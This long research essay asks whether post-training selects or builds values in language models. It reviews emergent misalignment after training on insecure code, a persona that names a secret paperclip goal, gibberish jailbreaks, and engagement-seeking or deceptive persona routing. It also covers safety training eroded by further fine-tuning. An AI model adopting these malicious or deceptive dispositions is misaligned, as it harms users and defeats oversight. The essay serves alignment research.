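Levine and colleagues measured Talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and levelled off after that. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose around the cutoff for the vintage models but stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model. This is good evidence that the cutoffs are broadly real, but the averages would barely change if a few hundred documents from after the cutoff were in the corpus.

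The second way is to ask the model about later events. Luo and colleagues asked each vintage model 1,744 questions and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate information beyond the question. No model correctly answered more than 0.1% of the questions about events after its cutoff. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, the highest figure was 0.9%, for the chat version of talkie.

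These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the models also failed most questions about events before their cutoffs. The best version of TypewriterLM answered 6.2% of those correctly, and talkie 34.5%. Models that fail most questions about events their training data covers will also miss most leaked events. TypewriterLM's 0.1% is a single correct answer out of 1,168. If the model recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, that answer implies about 16 leaked events. The true number could well be higher, since fewer documents in its corpus are likely to mention each leaked event.

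Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the catalogue had dated by their first year of publication, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. A volume that discusses the Civil Rights Act probably also contains later views about race, but those are much harder to test for because values, unlike events, usually have no date. Luo and colleagues say their tests may have missed leakage of later social values, because finding it requires eliciting particular answers and judging each one.

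Post-training can also introduce modern values. To teach talkie to converse, Levine and colleagues first trained it on material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. After this training, a smaller version answered in listicles, and Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing the answers in their training examples to contain only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for their first thousand examples, which people then checked.

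### The experiment that is missing

Talkie and its twin seem well suited to testing whether a value is new. A researcher could take the invented value of leaving the last step to the user and train both models on the same examples of it. If learning the value depends on something in modern text, the twin should learn it faster or apply it more widely. The same could be done with a value that people first wrote about after 1930. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on any vintage model.

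Levine and colleagues' own post-training comes closest, because it taught talkie, a model whose pretraining text ends in 1930, to behave like a chat assistant. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. But Levine and colleagues report no matching training for the twin, so we can't tell whether pretraining on modern text would have made this behavior easier to learn.

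They did compare vintage and modern models on a skill that nobody had in 1930, writing programs in Python. They gave each model a few example programs in its prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse, and their only correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Python was certainly absent from talkie's corpus, but people had been writing about ciphers for centuries.

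Tice and colleagues tried something similar with an invented character. They added stories about a virtuous being, known only by a special token, to the filtered corpus. When prompted to act as this being, the model chose misaligned actions less often than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. This suggests that a model can learn to associate good conduct with a new name. The being's conduct was based on a list of familiar virtues, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar one.

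Anyone who runs the missing experiment will have to account for the many differences between talkie and its twin besides their values. Talkie has no information about modern life, and it was trained on scanned pages full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional scans of old books learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, or 70% if a program first cleans up the text. Talkie is also weak at some tasks that should suit it. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found it only modestly strong at writing in the style of a particular decade. If talkie learned an invented value more slowly than its twin, that might be because it learns everything more slowly.

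One remedy would be to train both models on an old value too, such as keeping promises. Suppose talkie needs twice as many examples as its twin to learn to keep promises, and five times as many to learn the invented value. Only the gap beyond the factor of two would count as evidence that modern text had helped the twin learn the invented value in particular.

### Analogues that no filter removes

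Even a perfect cutoff removes less than one might expect. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which appeared in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot" and has artificial workers rise up and kill every human but one. Mary Shelley had written about a creature turning on its maker more than a century earlier. A model trained on nothing written after 1930 could therefore learn a fairly detailed concept of an artificial servant that rebels. It would learn even more about servants who obey, from the faithful retainers of Victorian novels to P. G. Wodehouse's Jeeves, who manages his employer's life while appearing only to carry out instructions.

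Values that seem recent often have older precedents as well. The phrase "informed consent" entered American law in 1957, but in 1914 the judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, in a case about an operation that a patient had refused, that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to their own body. Talkie's training text includes case law, so it may include that opinion. If someone trained talkie to insist on informed consent, it would be hard to tell whether they had given it a new value or a new name for the one Cardozo described.

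Comfort with being switched off, which Marks and colleagues list among the traits that seldom appear in fiction, looks like a better candidate, because no one before 1931 wrote about chatbots that accept being shut down. But schoolbooks of the time told of Cincinnatus, who gave up absolute power over Rome and went back to his farm, and Stoic philosophers advised their readers to leave life as calmly as a guest leaves a dinner. Whether a model could use such material when learning to accept a shutdown depends on how it generalises, which can't be determined from a list of the documents in its corpus.

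Deleting the analogues too would mean removing almost every story in which one person serves, obeys or steps aside for another. A model trained on what was left might not understand what an assistant is.

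## Whether post-training selects a value or builds one

Even if we know exactly what a corpus contains, we don't know what a model learned from it. Another way to define "new" is therefore by whether post-training selected the value from what the base model had already learned or had to construct it.

Marks and colleagues argue for selection in what they call the persona selection model. In this model, post-training picks out and refines one persona, the Assistant, which users then talk to. If they are right, training a model to be honest mostly means getting it to treat the Assistant as one of the honest characters it can already play. They don't claim the idea as their own, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

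### Training examples as evidence about a character

To continue a page well, a base model needs some estimate of who is writing it. A page that opens with a misspelt insult will probably not go on to a careful proof. Marks and colleagues describe post-training in similar terms. At the start, the model gives some probability to each of the many characters that the Assistant might be. Training on an example raises the probability of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the others. This is Bayes' rule:

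P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character).

Suppose, for illustration, that the base model assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to the Assistant being malicious, and that a malicious programmer is four times as likely as an ordinary one to write a given piece of insecure code. Each independent example then multiplies the odds of malice by four. Five examples multiply them by 1,024, which makes a malicious Assistant about as likely as not, and ten make it nearly certain. A few examples can therefore change a lot of behaviour, because they only have to identify the character, and the model has already learned how such a character behaves elsewhere.

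On the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) only updates these probabilities. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong.

The Assistant also doesn't have to match any one character in the corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes post-training as shaping an assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and warns that the result may have values nobody intended. In that case, post-training selects existing fragments but may combine them for the first time.

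### The evidence for selection

Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and afterwards it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. We would expect this if the model treats its training examples as evidence about a character, because a programmer who hides flaws in a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than a teacher who demonstrates them.

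The same pattern appears where no malice is involved. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Bird names don't imply that number, but a person who used those names might well have believed it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into components called features, and trained it on part of the model's pretraining data. They then compared the features' activity before and after training on bad advice. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed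 misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. In pretraining documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, have linked similar features to web documents about villains.

Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and conveys far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

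Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar structure for other traits. They measured the difference between a model's average activity when it displays a trait and when it does not. This difference is called a persona vector (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Marks and colleagues emphasise that prompts and training both shift a model along the same vectors. If a prompt that asks for an evil character and a dataset that trains one change the same thing inside the network, training may have the same effect as a prompt but make it permanent.

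The Assistant seems to have a precursor in base models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 roles, such as jester, consultant and ghost, while answering 240 questions. They averaged each model's activity for each role and looked for the directions along which the averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and the default Assistant lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues could compare only one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, with its base model, and the directions in the two were nearly identical. The comparison used text that the post-trained model had written, so it shows only that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them. But when Lu and colleagues pushed base models along the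 related Assistant Axis, the text those models wrote favoured helpful people such as consultants and coaches.

That is good evidence that post-training did not have to build a helpful professional from nothing. It is weaker evidence about any particular value, because consultants disagree about how frank to be with a client. Much of the other internal evidence has the same limitation. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions can be read as easily from the activity of base models as from that of post-trained models. This shows that the representations came from pretraining, but a model can represent anger without being disposed to act on it. Marks and colleagues add that the features researchers can interpret may come disproportionately from pretraining, which would make the evidence seem to favour selection more than it does.

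Marks and colleagues' most vivid example has a similar weakness. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and started its reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the stock example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the goal almost certainly came from text the model was trained on. But the model had to name a secret goal to complete the sentence, so its answer shows what it can simulate rather than what it values.

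### The case for construction

The networks that mastered chess and Go through reinforcement learning started from random weights, so training had no characters to select from. Donoway and colleagues' results with chess puzzles suggest that a pretrained model can also learn something from scratch. Neither result involves a moral value, but they rule out the general claim that training can only select.

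Marks and colleagues themselves describe how post-training might build a drive that no persona has. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn a simple routine that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if no persona wanted it. They call this the router view, after the mechanism that chooses the persona.

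In the other example, which concerns deception, a base model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could also learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case the system would deceive people although neither character lies, and the deception could not be explained by finding a dishonest character among those the base model had learned.

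Marks and colleagues expect such a router to be crude and to generalise poorly outside the situations covered in post-training. A drive that disappears in new situations would hardly count as a value. But if a drive persisted across varied situations, it would be a value that post-training had constructed, and new in that sense, even if pretraining had supplied every persona the router used.

Some evidence from inside models also suggests that post-training builds values. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models. These made up less than 1% of features in one study, but they often concern refusals, false information and questions about the model's emotions. One would expect to find the values that developers train most deliberately in these areas. It isn't clear whether these features extend an existing character or belong to something built from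 scratch.

The balance between selecting values and building them may change as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues think that training on tasks with no human precedent, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once, could make models less like personas. But text about earlier AI assistants keeps entering the pretraining corpus, which gives later post-training a more detailed character to select. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially.

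### The dispute about capabilities

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also disagreed about whether reinforcement learning and other post-training add abilities that the base model lacks. Marks and colleagues report a common view among some developers that it adds little, but the studies they cite, on encryption schemes and chess puzzles, support different answers. Part of the disagreement is about how reliably a base model must succeed at a task before it counts as having the ability. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model solves it every time, one researcher can say that training elicited the ability and another that training taught it.

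Earlier experiments suggest an answer between selecting and building. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) used small artificial models whose abilities they knew. In one test, they took a model that could count one letter in a string and trained it to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the training data, so the model could succeed by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Across such tests, fine-tuning usually left the original ability in place and added a thin layer of processing on top, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour. The wrapper was new, but the model still relied mostly on what it had learned in pretraining.

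These studies concern capabilities, and their results do not carry over directly to values. A base model can write both a cruel letter and a kind one, and post-training changes which it tends to write. A model can also learn a new cipher without any change in its values. But the invented value of leaving the last step to the user requires no new ability, since any model that can write a whole speech can write all but the closing line. Post-training might therefore construct values even if it never added capabilities.

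### How selection shades into construction

A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however small. It follows that every disposition anyone can describe has some probability *p* of showing up in what the base model writes for an assistant. By the usual measure in information theory, picking out something with probability *p* takes

log₂(1/*p*) bits.

This comes to 1 bit for a disposition with a probability of one half, about 10 bits for 1 in 1,000, and about 20 for 1 in a million. In the insecure code example, malice had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each piece of code supplied 2 bits of evidence, so five pieces were enough to make malice about as likely as not.

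Suppose a base model plays a frank adviser half the time and a tactful one half the time. Training it to always be frank takes one bit of information and is a clear case of selection. Now suppose developers list 1,000 topics, toss a coin for each, and train the model to be frank about the topics that land heads and tactful about the rest. If the base model treats the topics independently, this pattern has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and takes 1,000 bits to specify. The base model could in principle have produced it, but the pattern came entirely from the training examples. Other patterns, such as being frank about work and tactful about family, fall between these extremes, and there is no obvious number of bits at which selection becomes construction. Researchers can estimate how much information a model took from its training with a measure called excess description length, but this doesn't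 provide a threshold either.

This makes it too easy to claim that post-training selected a value. Since *p* is never zero, someone can always reply that the base model could already play such a character, and it is easy to invent a suitable one after seeing what the model does. Marks and colleagues are open about results that seem to contradict their account, but they find a compatible explanation for each. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, they suggested that the network was trying to combine inconsistent beliefs about the Assistant. When strings of gibberish made models comply with harmful requests, they attributed this to something like a software bug. These explanations may be right, but the more results an account can accommodate, the less support it gets from any one of them.

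One remedy is to test the base model before training. Give it a page on which someone repeatedly chooses between two options, always in line with the value in question. If the base model treats the choices as coin tosses, it will give the next one a probability of 50%, however long the series. If it initially gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a character who always chooses this way, ten consistent choices make that character about as likely as not, so the next choice gets about 75%. After twenty choices, it gets nearly 100%. This makes "could already express" a testable claim. But models can also pick up arbitrary patterns from a prompt, so a high probability might only mean that the base model had found the rule. A better test would look for something that the examples do not show.

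### Whether the traits of a character arrive together

A character has a set of traits. If training on one trait selects a character, the character's other traits should appear too, even though no training example showed them. If training instead builds a value from the examples alone, we have no reason to expect those other traits.

Emergent misalignment looks like a clear success for selection on this test, but what Nadaf calls the accumulation account could also explain it. On this account, training changes whatever parts of the network help with the narrow task, and some of those parts also control other behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites related work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who argue that models learn broad misalignment because it is easier to find in training than the narrow kind. Traits could then arrive together without the model drawing any conclusion about a character.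 The security-course experiment counts against a simple version of this account, because the model's other behaviour differed even though the code was nearly the same.

Nadaf tested the two accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He presented the same answer once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and used the differences in the model's activity to find a small set of directions that represent who is speaking. When he blocked those directions throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So the model already had directions that could produce broad misalignment before it was trained on the bad advice.

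The experiment doesn't show that this structure came from pretraining, since the model had already been through post-training. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so we can't tell whether blocking them had a separate effect on the spread to other topics. In Nadaf's own runs, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code in an educational setting. This model's answers therefore lacked the contrast that best supports selection, although Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training.

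A more direct check is to see which traits a model acquires in training. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of one open model, each on a different narrow set of harmful answers. All six became broadly harmful, giving at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65% to 97% of the test questions. The researchers then asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one.

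Harmful conduct and a harmful self-description therefore appeared together in only three of the six versions. A defender of selection could say that the other three had adopted a deceptive persona, since villains seldom describe themselves as villains. But the same defender could equally have claimed support for selection if all six had described themselves as misaligned. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting persona will be. For the test to provide strong evidence, researchers would have to predict before training which traits should accompany which examples, perhaps by measuring how often they occur together in text the base model generates.

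Harmful training also seems to damage the characters a model can play, as well as selecting among them. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before training on insecure code and 73% after. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%. Much of the change therefore came from fine-tuning on code in general, but the insecure code made it worse. If post-training only selected a character, the others should have stayed as they were.

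*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that fits neither account neatly. The experimenters trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on 8,000 short stories about people. In one version, when someone tells the characters not to do something, helpful characters talk about bees and dismissive characters talk about crows. Another version swapped the two habits to check that neither was simply easier to learn. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in ordinary conversations about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, the preference reversed.

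The pretraining corpus is unlikely to contain a character who responds to prohibitions with facts about bees, so the training must have created this habit. But the habit appeared mainly in the kind of character that had shown it in the stories, which the model presumably knew from pretraining. The experiment appears to combine selecting and building, with a new trait attached to a character the model already had.

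The same work includes a case closer to a value. In another set of stories, a helper's body language suggests that they like spreadsheets and dislike comforting people, though they never say so and give good help with both. After training on these stories, the Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories that suggested the opposite tastes. It also became more likely to choose logic puzzles over finding a film or novel to suit a mood (61%, compared with 36% after neutral stories), although neither activity appeared in the stories. We would expect this if post-training selects a value, because people who enjoy spreadsheets probably enjoy puzzles more than most people do. However, the model only stated its choices and did not have to carry out the tasks.

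The coin-flip result supports selection less than it first seems to. Post-training mostly shapes what the Assistant says, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the harmless outcome while continuing the user's words, so its preference had spread to text where nobody had trained it. A scrupulous character would prefer a question about dice to a plan for poisoning a city, but a model that merely simulated such a character would still give a fair coin even odds. Marks and colleagues count the result as evidence against the view that post-trained models are still pure predictors of text. They suggest that the network itself may have absorbed the preference, that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Only the last of these has an obvious precedent in the pretraining data, where many authors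 are kind to their heroes.

### Whether models revert under further training

If post-training only selects, the dispositions it passed over should still be in the model, and further training might bring them back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this happens, and call the tendency elasticity. They trained several open models on example answers and saved three copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss (a measure of prediction error) in all 27 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. They take this to mean that models resist moving away from pretraining, but the loss may also have been lower because the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

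Their second experiment bears more directly on values. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training lost their safety fastest at first, then more slowly. A parallel test with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the pattern by analogy with a spring, which pulls back harder the further it is stretched.

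Ji and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Under certain assumptions about how probability is spread over texts, they show that further training changes a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same constant for every dataset.

Olmo 3's pretraining text was about 1,700 times larger than its set of chat examples. If the rule held exactly, further training would disturb what the model learned from the chat examples more than what it learned in pretraining, by the same factor. But the derivation assumes the model trained on all the data together, and Tice and colleagues found that the timing of documents in training matters a good deal.

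A model can also lose a trained value without returning to its pretrained behavior. Ji and colleagues used unsafe answers for the second round of training, so the models were learning to give unsafe answers as well as forgetting their safety training. Training on data that is neither safe nor unsafe would separate these two effects more cleanly, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training.

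Models can also return to what post-training taught them. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on harmless examples. The misalignment was gone after 200 of them. Such a quick return is good evidence that the earlier disposition had survived, whichever stage of training it came from. It is much weaker evidence about where the lost disposition came from. If a model were trained to be frank or tactful about each of 1,000 topics, with a coin toss deciding which, it would probably also forget those assignments under further training, even though they had come entirely from its training examples.

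## How much information it takes to install a value

If the difference between selecting an existing value and constructing a new one is a matter of degree, a value's novelty can be measured as the number of bits that someone has to add to a base model before it reliably acts on the value. A value that takes 20 million bits owes much more to later training than one that takes 20, which was almost present already. This measure came from a debate about skills, and applying it to values raises a problem that didn't arise there.

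### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of good answers and got a capable assistant, which they named LIMA, for "less is more for alignment". From this result they drew the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use when answering users.

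Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence came mostly from open-ended chat, where better style can be mistaken for a better answer. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 solved grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the GSM8K copy's on 0.24%. In further tests, about 100 examples were enough to teach the format of the answers, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands.

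If a judge can prefer a wrong answer to a sum because it reads well, a judge can also mistake a warm manner for kindness, which is a problem for anyone testing for values. But this finding is evidence against only one part of the hypothesis, the claim that a few examples bring out a model's best performance. A model could need thousands of examples and still get most of its ability from pretraining.

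Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to define "superficial" precisely by where in the network the change happens. They took the base version of Llama 2 and trained only its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate the chat version. This recovered on average 58% of the chat version's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain in safety, cutting the smaller model's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests from 66% to zero. Training the same base model on the 1,000 LIMA examples instead raised the rate from 66% to 84%, so those examples of good answers did not teach it to refuse.

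Refusal comes closest to a value among the things Chen and colleagues tested, and it also looks the most superficial. But they also found that the chat version differed most from the base version in the first ten or so tokens of an answer. A model that has learned to open with an apology may have learned little else. A final layer is also large. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it contains about 131 million numbers, or about 2 billion bits at the usual precision.

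### The shortest program

Supporters of the hypothesis had variously argued that a few examples, changes to a few parameters, or a good prompt is enough to adapt a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues saw that all three claims are about how much information adaptation takes, and put them on a single scale.

They define a task *T* by four things: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution *p* over the inputs, and a scoring function *S* that rates an output *y* for an input *x*. For grade-school maths, *S* is 1 if *y* solves problem *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The score of a program *P* is its average rating over inputs drawn from *p*, so here it is the share of problems that the program solves. If θ stands for the weights of a model, the complexity of the task at performance δ, given that model, is

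C(*T*, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ.

The program may do anything with the weights, including retraining them. What counts is how much the programmer has to write down.

The definition includes the performance level δ because excellent performance can require a longer program than mediocre performance. This also answers Raghavendra and colleagues, whose finding then describes how the required length increases with δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be for the adaptation to count as superficial, since they see no principled way to choose a threshold.

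Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for a task in general, because no procedure can determine for every task whether a given program is the shortest that works. Any program that works sets an upper limit on that length. A short program therefore proves that a task takes little information, but a long search that finds only long programs doesn't prove that it takes a lot.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in Python and did not count standard software libraries towards the length. They used three methods:

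| Method | What the program stores | What it does with the model | Length of the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Compressed training examples | Unpacks the examples and trains on them | 2,832 bits |
| Adapter | The weights of a small add-on network | Attaches the add-on | 8,376 bits |
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Puts the prompt before every question | 3,704 bits |

The compression uses the model itself. A text that the model assigns probability *P* takes about log₂(1/*P*) bits to store, the same formula that gives the number of bits needed to select a disposition. Predictable text therefore takes few bits. For instance, the program doesn't have to store the grammar of English, because the model already predicts it.

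### What a skill costs

The three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of those bits are code. The shortest programs generally used a prompt, and if this one did, the prompt took only about 650 bits. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long.

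Prompts did best among the shortest programs, stored examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. Training only the final layer, as Chen and colleagues had done, gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. Pretraining contributed most of the accuracy on GSM8K, where no program got an Olmo3-7B with random weights above 1.1%, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%.

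Reaching the top of the range sometimes took a very large number of bits. SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, stopped improving on GSM8K only at about 5×10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter, so the program probably just stored a fully retrained copy. But the data used for the retraining compresses to about 3×10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce much the same model at less than a thousandth of the length. The figure of 5×10¹⁰ therefore reflects the method more than the task, and it shows how loose these upper limits can be.

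For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, information beyond the first 10⁴ bits or so hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training reduces the information needed to reach it. They point out that both models' post-training had included training data for the two main tasks, which may explain part of this reduction.

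### Training a handful of numbers

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and colleagues approached the same question by training only small random subsets of a model's parameters to see how few they needed. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters come to 1,600 bits, and 10,000 parameters come to 160,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues suggest that how performance improves with the number of trained parameters could help distinguish elicitation from teaching.

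Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further by choosing more carefully what each parameter does. Their method changes a weight matrix *W* to

*W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

Here *U*, Σ and *V* come from *W* and describe the main directions in which it acts, and the *P*s are fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ. Many layers can share these numbers, so changing one can shift the whole network slightly. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Training 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

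Morris and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A worked solution contains much besides the method, such as the choice of words, and a model trained to imitate it has to fit all of that. A reward that only marks an attempt right or wrong carries at most one bit, but that bit is entirely about the task. If this is right, the amount of information needed to install a value may also depend heavily on whether developers demonstrate the value or reward it.

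These 208 bits are not directly comparable with the 4,358 above because they leave out the code. The model had also been through post-training before the experiment began. In another evaluation by Morris and colleagues, the same model scored 88.2% with no extra training, so part of the gain from 76% may come from answering in the expected format. Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models to reach every level of performance, which Morris and colleagues think may be because Qwen's pretraining data included problems like these. If so, the measure worked as intended, since a model that learned more in pretraining should need less added later.

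A follow-up removed some of these doubts. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from four families, several of them base models, with as few as one dial. They replaced reinforcement learning with a search that tries a setting, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. With up to four dials, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning. When they scored each model on its most likely answer, the search overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy on the larger models after an average of about 2,000 attempted problems. Since each attempt was either right or wrong, the search had by then received at most about 2,000 bits of feedback about the task.

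### From skills to values

All these experiments concern skills, mostly arithmetic, but the definition can be extended to values. The inputs are dilemmas from many areas of life, the outputs are the model's choices, and the scoring function gives 1 when the model makes the choice the value requires. The complexity of a value at δ is the length of the shortest program that makes the base model choose as the value requires in a fraction δ of dilemmas not used to build the program.

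The dilemmas have to set the value against something else the model might prefer. Otherwise, the base model will agree with the value most of the time anyway, and installing it will seem to take almost no information. Someone also has to decide what the value requires in each case, and where careful people disagree, no program can score much above their level of agreement. With these caveats, one could measure how much information it takes to install a value before and after a developer's post-training, and treat the decrease as a rough measure of what post-training contributed.

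The choice of δ matters as much for values as for skills. Take the model that must be frank or tactful about each of 1,000 topics according to a coin toss. Half agreement costs nothing, since guessing achieves it. Information theory gives the least number of bits for higher agreement as about

1,000 × (1 − H(δ)), where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

This comes to 189 bits for 75% agreement, 531 for 90% and 919 for 99%. Any claim about how many bits a value takes therefore needs to include the level of agreement.

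Most values are more regular than a list of coin tosses, and some evidence about people suggests that they compress well. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them in plain language. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, which included political opinions and moral judgements, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the information that the second model could extract from the ratings. For political opinions, sorting everyone into two groups, each with its own description, kept 51%. Once both models have the two descriptions, it takes one bit to specify which group a person belongs to. Moral judgements were harder to sort into a few groups.

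Predicting what someone would say is easier than acting as they would, and Sorensen and colleagues trained the second model to make such predictions. Still, the result makes it plausible that a few sentences can convey much of a value to a model pretrained on as much text as these were.

### Why describable values are cheap

The main objection to measuring novelty in bits is that a short description can specify almost any value, even one that nobody has ever held, to a model that has learned English from its pretraining data. The description can be short because the model already has the concepts the description uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two parties who share a model need to send each other only the difference between what the model would generate and what they mean.

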